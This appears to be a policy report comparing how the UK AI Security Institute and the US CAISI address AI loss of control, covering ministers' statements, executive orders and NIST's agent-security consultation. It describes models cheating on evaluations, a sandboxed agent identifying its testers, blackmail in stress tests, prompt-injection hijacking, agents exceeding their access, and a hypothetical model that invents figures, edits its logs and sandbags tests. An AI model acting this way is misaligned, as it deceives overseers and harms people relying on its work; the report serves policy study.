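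Most of these reports come from the institute's Red Team, named after the security term for people who play the attacker. The same group also publishes new ways of breaking the safeguards on commercial models. So the security approach has changed who does some of the alignment testing without displacing it.

Some of the institute's findings matter even to an official concerned only with hacking. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This resembles specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A score obtained by cheating does not measure how much the model could help a criminal. In another exercise, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing. Despite their precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name,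 inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can tell who is testing it could, in principle, behave differently during the test.

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations. According to the House of Lords Library, the report found that some of the abilities a model would need to escape human control "are improving". This finding gives little indication of how likely a model is to use those abilities, and the institute is using its 2026 sabotage tests and simulations to try to find out.

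### MI5, the House of Lords and the prime minister

On 16 October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he described terrorists using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and states using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He then turned to what he called the next frontier, "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

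McCallum hedged carefully, calling the risks "potential" and "future", warning about hype and scaremongering, and saying he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". He described himself as, on the whole, a tech optimist. He argued only that it would be reckless to ignore the possibility, and that MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute ought to be thinking about it now. In the part of the speech on AI, he announced no new unit, budget or power. LBC reported that British spies had begun work on the problem, which seems a fair reading of McCallum's "We're on the case", though we can't tell from that remark how much work was under way.

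McCallum's remark that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" is the most interesting line in the speech for the argument over whether a threat requires intent. The head of MI5, a service that exists to stop hostile people, was saying that something can be a threat without being hostile. He blurred the point a little by introducing the subject with a joke about MI5's record against "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries", which makes AI sound like another enemy. But the substance of the speech fits the broad American definition of a threat better than the one in Britain's protective security guidance.

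It also fits the institute's staffing. Adam Beaumont, the interim director until Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell took over, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. The advisory board includes Yoshua Bengio and people from national security. Officials in this circle would not have found it odd to hear a spy chief talk about loss of control.

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, quoted McCallum's sentence in a question for debate on 8 January 2026. He asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI "safe and controllable". The House of Lords Library, which prepares neutral background papers for members, wrote a briefing for the debate. The briefing gives a good idea of what a well-informed legislator would have believed at the time, though it does not make policy.

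The briefing uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s distinction between passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competitors are automating and they feel they must too. In the active kind, the system undermines human control, either because someone designed it to or because it is misaligned. The briefing's example of misalignment is a stress test in a made-up company, where models with harmless business goals resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information.

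According to the briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, that would become a significant risk. The briefing also listed the institute's Control and Alignment teams as part of the government's work against loss of control, as the staff had described them in March 2025. By this stage an outsider could connect the mandate to a specific team. The briefing also mentions the science department's Central AI Risk Function, which worked with the institute to coordinate action on AI risks, including loss of control, and a study the government had commissioned from RAND on how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents. In July 2025, RAND recommended that governments agree on a definition, set criteria for detecting such incidents, and consider making companies report them.

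Ministers were measured. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in December 2025 that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention". He stopped short of saying that the government itself considered it a threat. In July 2026, Berger, who spoke to Fortune (2026) for an article on the campaign group ControlAI, still listed formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a national and global security threat among the goals not yet achieved.

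On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He called this a dangerous tipping point. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

Burnham relied on a letter that the institute's directors had sent him the day before. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that there are "no known methods" to make sure a model always does what its developers want. They thought AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about this (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,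 calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham read that qualification out to the committee and said the outlook was not "all doom".

He wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
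- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

This list starts with misalignment and loss of control and ends with criminals. Kyle's press release of February 2025 listed only criminals and weapons. Burnham kept the ordinary security agenda, and gave much of the same statement to a cyber security bill and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had enabled. He presented ordinary security and loss of control as parts of one problem. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

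### How firm the place is

The AI Security Institute's mandate rests on documents that a minister could quickly replace. No act of Parliament establishes the institute or says what it must study. When it was renamed, Kyle ended its focus on bias with one sentence in a press release, and no law would stop a later minister from doing the same to alignment. The institute's research agenda describes itself as a snapshot that may change with government priorities.

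Ministers can also move the whole institute. In July 2026 Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced the institute's transfer to the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving the department's responsibilities around would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. For the institute the move looks more like a promotion, because it now sits close to a prime minister who quotes its letters. The risk is that it depends on that prime minister's interest, which the next one may not share.

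The institute's access to models is weaker still. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. They think the arrangement has worked well so far, and credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A voluntary tester may also learn things that a regulator would not, because engineers tend to talk more freely without lawyers present.

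In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation that this was "because they're American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration then reversed the request, as the Telegraph reported on 11 October, and developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

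The interruption lasted only seventeen days, but new models now arrive every few weeks, and the British government had no legal means to shorten it. It would also have affected some of the work on loss of control more than the rest. Researchers need access to an unreleased model to test whether it would sabotage safety research, while the Alignment team can prove theorems about training without any company's permission.

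Critics in Parliament have pressed the government on both points. In a Lords debate in January 2026, one speaker complained that ministers had promised binding rules for the most powerful models and then stalled, leaving companies unsure what to prepare for (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Onwurah wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies "remain sufficient" or whether the government is considering legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

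The government has never said it opposes an AI law. Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, and in January 2025, a month before the renaming, ministers said they intended to make the institute a statutory body and would consult on legislation. According to the House of Lords Library, they had published no legislation by the end of that year. Liz Kendall, who followed Kyle as technology secretary, told the Commons science committee in December 2025 that she was thinking more about "specific areas where we may need to act" than about one big bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that, a year later, Burnham's government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent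 evaluation.

This argument has some force when applied to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, the events of September showed whose wishes they put first, and a British law could reach them mainly through their sales in Britain. The argument is much weaker when applied to AISI. Parliament could write loss of control into a statutory purpose for the institute without any other country's consent, and a minister who wanted to drop the subject would then have to change the law. Burnham has also acknowledged a problem with waiting, telling the committee that the world could not delay action until the G20 leaders meet under British chairmanship in November 2027.

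## How loss of control nearly vanished from the American mandate

AISI's staff wrote loss of control into their published plans within a month of the renaming, and ministers eventually followed them. Nothing similar happened in Washington. The two main texts on what the American government looks for in advanced AI, the June 2025 statement that created CAISI and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, don't mention that an AI system could act against its operators without an enemy causing it to. An earlier presidential order had mentioned this risk in a single clause.

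### What Washington had in 2024

On 30 October 2023, two days before Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It defined a class of powerful models and required their developers to report safety test results to the government. The definition covered models that could, for example, make weapons of mass destruction much easier for amateurs to build, enable powerful cyberattacks, or permit the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. It stayed in force for about fifteen months.

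The institute did little with that clause. The Commerce Department summed up the institute's strategic vision, published in May 2024, in two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. These are broad enough to cover misalignment, along with almost anything else. The institute's first major draft guidance, that July, was about people misusing models. In joint tests with the British institute late in the year, its staff measured models' abilities in areas such as biology, hacking and software development, rather than their inclinations.

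Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety, such as aligning AI with human values, to protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks. The wording did change in this way, but the briefing makes the earlier US alignment work, which was much smaller than the UK's, sound more substantial than it was.

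### Six tasks for CAISI

The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI six tasks in its June 2025 statement. The table shows how much work on misalignment each one allows.

| Task | Room for misalignment |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems | Some, if "security" includes how the system itself behaves |
| Sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" | Little, since the examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
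| Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Almost none |
| Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, including "covert, malicious behavior" | A good deal, but only in foreign systems |
| Develop evaluation methods with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies | Whatever those agencies want |
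| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and ensure American dominance of AI standards | None |

Loss of control would fit most naturally under the second task, whose list of examples is open, like the one in Kyle's press release. But Kyle's examples illustrated "serious AI risks", a phrase that can include a risk nobody has seen yet. The word "demonstrable" in the second task makes such a risk harder to include, and in June 2025 an official could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated loss of control outside a laboratory.

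The word "capabilities" narrows the task further. Testers measure a capability by telling a model to do something and seeing whether it can. Misalignment shows up in what a model does without being told to, so a center could run capability tests for years without learning much about misalignment.

The fourth task comes closest to loss of control with the phrase "covert, malicious behavior." This is a fair description of scheming, but the statement ties it to the use of adversaries' systems and pairs it with backdoors, which are hidden functions that somebody planted. CAISI has a clear instruction to look for, for example, a Chinese coding model that quietly writes insecure software for American customers. The fourth task doesn't apply if an American model does the same thing because of an accident in training, even though the customers are just as exposed.

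This distinction is odd, because the test for hidden behavior would be nearly the same for Chinese and American models. CAISI later tested Chinese models, and staff who learned to find hidden behavior in them could use much of that skill on American ones.

The statement doesn't forbid alignment testing. Its introduction says the change will let the department identify "vulnerabilities and threats within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad". A misaligned American model could count as such a threat, particularly under NIST's broad definition of the term. A determined director could have used that sentence to justify a program of alignment testing. The justification would have been weak, though, because none of the six tasks repeats the idea for American systems, and a skeptical superior could have pointed to the word "demonstrable".

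If a foreign government required American companies to test their models for loss of control, the sixth task might even oblige CAISI to treat the requirement as a burden and resist it.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409 had a more specific origin. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the order to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. The order's text is consistent with that account.

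The official version, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with a promise to confront "any and all threats to our country". A misaligned model could be one of those threats, but the sentence contains no instructions. The policy that follows is to protect American inventions from theft by adversaries and to harden government and private computer systems against "external threats", which would not seem to include an AI agent that a bank has installed on its own network.

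Section 2 is about ordinary cyber defense. Agencies are to protect their networks, help hospitals and local utilities get defensive AI tools, and set up a clearinghouse under the Treasury for finding and patching software flaws. Some of this would also help against a rogue agent, since patching a flaw closes it to every attacker.

Section 3 directs a group of departments to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defense officials. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, helps to design the process, but the NSA director doesn't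 have to consult it about particular models.

Participating developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The government's access is subject to protections, including "insider-risk" requirements. An insider here appears to mean an official who might leak the model, and there is no mention of the possibility that the model itself might be the insider.

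The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as those at MITRE and MIT, assess the evaluation standards. This seems sensible and would make the cyber test more reliable, but the test would still cover only hacking.

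Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer illegally. This specifically includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a crime. In both cases, the offender is a person. If an agent breaks into a company by itself, prosecutors have to find a person who used it to do so, and the main federal hacking statute generally requires that the person acted knowingly or intentionally. A developer who didn't expect the break-in would be hard to convict. Perhaps that is how it should be, but it means the section doesn't address agents that break into computers on their own.

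One American text from the same week does mention control. Trump's 5 June memorandum on the use of AI for national security requires that the systems agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The government set this condition for the AI it would use for defense and intelligence, but not for the same models when companies sell them to everyone else.

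### A deceptive model below the threshold

The threshold is secret, so suppose the NSA sets it at 70 points out of 100. A company trains a model for accounting and office work and teaches it very little about hacking. In about one in 20 long tasks, the model falls behind, invents the missing figures, and edits its own log to hide this from reviewers. It almost never does this when the task looks like a test.

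The company asks the government whether the model is covered. The model scores 40 on the cyber benchmark, so the NSA director doesn't designate it. Because the 30-day access period applies only to covered models, it never starts, and the government has no part in choosing who gets the model early. The company releases the model, and a few months later a hospital group, a pension fund and a city government are using it to prepare their accounts. If the invented figures then cause a loss, Section 4 doesn't help, since nobody used the model to break into a computer.

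Another company's model scores 75 and has never misled anyone. The government can examine that one for up to 30 days.

CAISI could still test the accounting model if the company agreed. But its staff would have to look for dishonesty on their own initiative, and under the rules in force since June 2026, they couldn't publish their findings.

The threshold would also miss a model that could score 80 on hacking but sandbagged, making deliberate mistakes to score 60. So an agency that doesn't test for deception can't be sure its cyber scores are accurate.

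Defenders of the order have a reasonable answer to the accounting example. Whatever its motives, a model can't do serious harm without the ability to, so a government can test for ability and not for motives. Ability is also easier to measure. A tester can see whether a model broke into a server, whereas people disagree about what it means for a model to want something. A model that tried to escape onto other computers would need many of the skills that the NSA is measuring. General-purpose models also tend to improve at many things together, so one that was good enough at deception to be really dangerous would probably be a good hacker too. On this view, the accounting model is a nuisance that auditors and courts can handle, and the models that could cause a catastrophe are all above the line.

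This is a good argument for measuring cyber skill first, but a weaker one for measuring nothing else. An agent with authorized access doesn't have to hack anything, as the briefing agent example showed, and organizations are granting that access quickly. A developer could also lower a model's cyber score by keeping hacking material out of its training data, without reducing any tendency to deceive people. The threshold determines only which models the government examines. If the government spends all 30 days it has with a covered model on hacking tests, it may learn how dangerous the model would be in a criminal's hands but very little about what the model would do without a criminal directing it.

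The Congressional Research Service makes a milder version of this point, warning that the voluntary structure could leave gaps in coverage if the criteria for covered models are "narrowly tailored". It also notes that major developers might decline to take part or that the review might be too short.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework that the order called for may close some of these gaps, but hardly anyone outside the government and a few companies can check. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished. More than a month later, CBS News found that the White House had still not released it.

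Most of what is known about the policy comes from people who have seen it or been told about it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cite three people familiar with the policy, who said it concentrates on the cybersecurity risks of the top American products and exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, which is an argument for leaving them until later. For loss of control, though, the exemption seems backward, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

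On 4 August, representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to review the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that officials would disclose the details only to the companies that attended, and that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were jointly leading the work. The participants were still discussing whether to meet again, so the framework may have been less final than the White House claimed.

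Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that the White House finished the framework weeks after rogue agents breached companies. Trump had signed the order before those breaches became public, so its drafters were understandably thinking mainly about human hackers. But the people who completed the framework had a recent example of loss of control to consider.

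In August the legal group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and it then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement between the two sides. In the government's 30 October reply, officials said they had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the records is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

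The government withheld that document under three exemptions in the act, including the one for classified information. This is hard to reconcile with Constantin's report in August that the benchmarks were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified it later, or some passages may refer to the thresholds, but outsiders can't tell.

Those seven pages may include something on loss of control. The evidence suggests they don't, since the order provides only for a cyber benchmark and the people who have described the framework to reporters describe a cyber test. But this evidence is indirect and doesn't justify claiming that the framework ignores the subject. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the public doesn't even know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.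 That last question matters to the British institute, which lost early access to new American models for 17 days that autumn.

Secrecy also affects who can object. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Outside alignment researchers are in a similar position, since they can't tell the government whether its tests would catch a deceptive model unless they know what the tests are.

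### CAISI in practice

The texts would matter less if CAISI had the people and the freedom to go beyond them, as AISI did. It has some of the people it would need. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer, reports that the center is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and that its head of AI safety used to lead alignment work on models at OpenAI. Two people familiar with the center's role said in the summer of 2026 that it was still testing frontier models and doing research, as it had under Biden.

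CAISI gets access to the models through voluntary agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements that NIST signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 provided for access to major new models before and after release, but not for publishing the test results. CAISI later made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described those three agreements, and Transformer found no explanation for the removal.

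The center's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026. He was known for research on whether a model's internal workings reveal information missing from its answers, and on how weaker supervisors can control stronger models. With that background, he might have taken a broad view of "threats within systems". The White House removed him after four days, partly, it seems, because it was hostile to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and, according to ABC News, resigned within a few months. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

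The center also had limited influence over a major decision. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a related model, Fable. CAISI is part of the department and seems to have tested one of the models only days earlier. But Transformer reports that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and launched it widely only after the administration approved in July.

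The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. If that is right, the American government has more power over the release of new models than the British government does. It has used that power in response to models' hacking skills, but there is no public sign that it has ever delayed a model for deceiving its testers.

In the same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why. Transformer reviewed the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their new models that summer, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to CAISI. This may understate what CAISI found, because companies choose what to credit and some of the work may be secret. But a body that can't publish has few ways to show its work is good, and outside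 researchers can't build on that work.

### The line to the White House

A month before the Associated Press reported on CAISI's informal line to the White House, Reuters, citing The Information, described how it came about. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the center. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

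Critics who see a threat to the center's independence told ABC News that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, and that politics could start to affect decisions on anything from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Findings about loss of control would be especially exposed to that kind of pressure. While a finding that a Chinese model has a backdoor suits almost everyone in Washington, a finding that the leading American model lies to its testers would embarrass an American company and could slow a product that the president wants to promote.

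Others think that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence, and perhaps more money. The events of June partly support them, because the center was then part of the Commerce Department and hardly anyone listened to it. An evaluator who works close to the people deciding on export controls might be listened to. The British institute gained similar proximity when it moved to the Cabinet Office, and its work on loss of control benefited.

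AISI kept publishing after it moved, and the prime minister read its doubts aloud to a parliamentary committee. CAISI, by contrast, stopped publishing reports within about two months of coming under shared management in about April 2026. That timing favors the critics, but it doesn't prove that the White House officials caused the halt, and the growth of classified testing might explain some of it. The more hopeful reading will look much stronger if CAISI starts publishing again under its new managers, including results that American companies dislike.

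Kratsios and Cairncross also have their own priorities. Cairncross's job is cybersecurity, so closer ties to his office would probably strengthen the center's work on hacking first. The White House told the Associated Press that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisory council. The report might be a better way to address loss of control than CAISI is now.

### Why it dropped out

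One possible explanation, based on the Commerce Department's word "demonstrable", is that officials wanted to test for risks they could measure. In 2025 it was easier to measure whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon than whether it might someday resist its operators. A small agency has to choose what to test, and it is reasonable for a standards body to value evidence. But the British institute was measuring components of loss of control that same spring, including the skills a model needs to copy itself, and by August 2026 agents had demonstrated the risk by breaking into real companies. The explanation therefore fits the 2025 statement fairly well but does little to explain the later silence.

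Hostility to the word "safety" probably mattered more. In 2024 the Commerce Department declared that "Safety fosters innovation". A year later Lutnick complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The term "AI safety" also covered loss of control, but for much of the administration it had come to mean rules about bias and speech, written by people who wanted to slow the industry down. The administration has also kept its preference for voluntary arrangements. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that when the administration announced an accord with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president was still praising cooperation with them over regulation.

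But Britain dropped the same word and kept the work on control. So dislike of the word can explain why American officials wanted a new name and tone, but not fully why nobody put the technical problem back under another heading, as the British staff did.

Competition with China helps to fill that gap. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government says that "America is in a race" and that it intends to win. A country in a race benefits from knowing about faults in its rival's products but finds faults in its own awkward, which would explain why CAISI's tasks mention hidden misbehavior only in adversaries' systems. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the August framework as an attempt to contain security risks without regulating so heavily that America loses to China. Competition doesn't have to push control aside, though, because a country that expects to depend on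 AI in a war has good reason to want AI that obeys. The June 2026 memorandum on national security systems shows that the administration understood this.

The order may focus on hacking simply because officials wrote it after Anthropic announced a model that was very good at hacking. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the result as an effort to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it couldn't stand aside. A narrow order was easier to agree on than a broad one, and cyberattacks were the danger that everyone involved already recognized.

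These explanations are reasonably compatible. Dislike of "safety" and the race with China shaped the 2025 statement, and alarm over Mythos then determined the subject of the 2026 order. None of them required anyone to decide that loss of control was unimportant, and there is no public record of such a decision. As a result, no one in the government has had to defend the omission, and it is easier to fix than a deliberate rejection would be, because an official could add a deception test to the benchmark without contradicting anything the administration has said.

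## Security standards for AI agents

On 8 January 2026, five months before Trump signed Executive Order 14409, CAISI's staff used NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to ask the public how to make AI agents secure. Agencies publish requests like this when they plan to write guidance and want to hear from specialists first. One sentence in the four-page document concerns misalignment.

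That sentence lists the risks that agents carry because they have a machine-learning model inside them:

- attacks through hostile data, such as instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads, or poisoned training data
- models in which somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor
- models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten security, for example because they "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives"

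MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described the request as part of the Trump administration's effort to shift NIST's focus from evaluating existential risks to security practices. Misalignment therefore became part of federal security work through a shift that could easily have excluded it.

### From a wrong goal to a crashed server

CAISI treated an uncompromised model as a security risk if the model's behavior could damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which security staff already protect. This approach avoided the question of what goals a model has.

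CAISI's researchers had seen such behavior in their own tests. NIST reports that models cheated on coding and hacking benchmarks. Some found walkthroughs online. On hacking tasks, some overwhelmed the target server until it crashed, without finding the intended weakness. On coding tasks, some switched off checks that would have exposed errors, or added code written only to pass the tests.

In a company, the same behaviors would be ordinary security failures. A crashed server is a loss of availability, a disabled check damages integrity, and a model that searches for answers wherever it can may open confidential files. An engineer can measure these failures without a theory of machine intentions, and they are "demonstrable" in the sense CAISI's founding statement requires.

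This translation misses some misaligned behavior, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its reply. It described an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. It has permission to read all of these sources, so it doesn't breach confidentiality in the technical sense.

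Anthropic also argued that NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident doesn't fit, because it depends on someone acting "without lawful authority" and the company using the agent gave it that authority. This objection applies to only part of the definition, which also covers violations of security policies and acceptable use policies. A company with a rule against inferring colleagues' salaries could therefore call it an incident when an agent does so.

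The company's survey of NIST's other publications is more persuasive. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning leaves out failures caused by design flaws, and a footnote in the guide to misuse excludes accidents. The guide to incident response gives seven examples, all beginning with an attacker. In April 2024, a draft profile of generative AI risks named misaligned goals and deceptive behavior by AI systems, but NIST removed those words from the final version that July. Biden was still president then, so the turn toward security under Trump can't explain the removal.

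Anthropic sells AI agents, and the same letter warned against overly prescriptive rules, so the company had a commercial reason to ask NIST for shared terminology and measurement rather than requirements. But its argument is based on NIST's own wording, which anyone can check.

### What CAISI asked, and what it knew best

The request has questions on threats, security practices, assessment and the environments agents work in, plus a general section. None of the questions mentions alignment. The only example of a control inside the model is resistance to prompt injection, the usual way of hijacking an agent. CAISI also told respondents it didn't want comments on chatbots that take no actions, or on people using agents for cyberattacks.

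Hijacking was the subject CAISI's staff knew best. In January 2025, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute, they published tests in which newly designed attacks raised the attack success rate against one agent from 11 percent to 81 percent. A defense that looks strong against known attacks may fail quickly against an attacker who studies it. CAISI later ran hijacking tests on Chinese models.

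Hijacking is also easier to test for than misalignment. The tester plants an instruction and checks whether the agent obeys it. A test for misalignment has no planted instruction, so the tester has to decide what the user really wanted and then notice that the agent did something else.

### The replies

Replies were due by 9 March. Respondents most often argued that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the replies. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this position.

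Respondents disagreed about why agents misbehave. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, put "Rogue Action" first among its four concerns in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), but it named prompt injection as a core cause, so much of what it calls rogue is hijacking. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, described a "synthetic insider threat", an agent that uses its legitimate access to pursue misaligned objectives. It claimed that conventional detection would miss such an agent entirely, which seems too strong, since access logs would still record what the agent did.

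The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, went furthest on alignment. Its *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) treated alignment as a security control, alongside resistance to attackers. It cited research in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive generally. The cheating spread less to other behavior when researchers explicitly permitted it in specific cases. CNAS wanted CAISI's standards to encourage developers to state the principles behind a model's behavior, train for sound reasoning as well as results, and test for misalignment throughout training. Such standards would address an agent's goals as well as what it can access.

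The think tank's other proposals deal with agents already in use. It wants a shared catalog of anomalous agent behavior, modeled on MITRE's catalog of hackers' techniques, so that a cloud provider and a software company mean the same thing when they report a problem. It also suggests that companies keep records of how agents behaved, though not necessarily what they wrote, for a minimum period such as 30 days. Some AI companies now promise business customers to store nothing, which protects privacy but leaves investigators little to study.

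*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, makes two main proposals. The first addresses misuse through a standard system of credentials for people who want access to the most powerful hacking capabilities. The second is to oversee agents while they run, because an agent can depart from its authorized purpose even when its credentials are valid.

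For that second purpose, the foundation wants companies to report near misses as well as harm, and wants CAISI to explore measures of "intent deviation". An agent that was asked to book travel but started reading payroll files would presumably score high. The foundation also suggests risk budgets, which cap the total exposure an agent can create over a long job. For example, a budget might let an agent send 20 messages outside the company and then require a person to approve any more, even if each message looks harmless.

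Intent deviation will be hard to measure. Anthropic pointed out that agents are useful because they can find ways to do a task that the user did not spell out, and that whether the user would welcome one often depends on context the agent can't see. A strict measure would flag resourceful agents along with misaligned ones. Still, the proposal shows that people outside AI safety groups were also concerned about agents exceeding their authority.

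### Unreliable agents

Five researchers at Princeton University, including Kapoor and Narayanan, thought that CAISI's examples of uncompromised models were too narrow. Their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argued that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat", since an agent can endanger security simply by behaving differently each time.

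The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, repeating each task five times. Their twelve metrics cover four categories borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it performs when conditions change, and predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety is how often it breaks set constraints and how much harm results.

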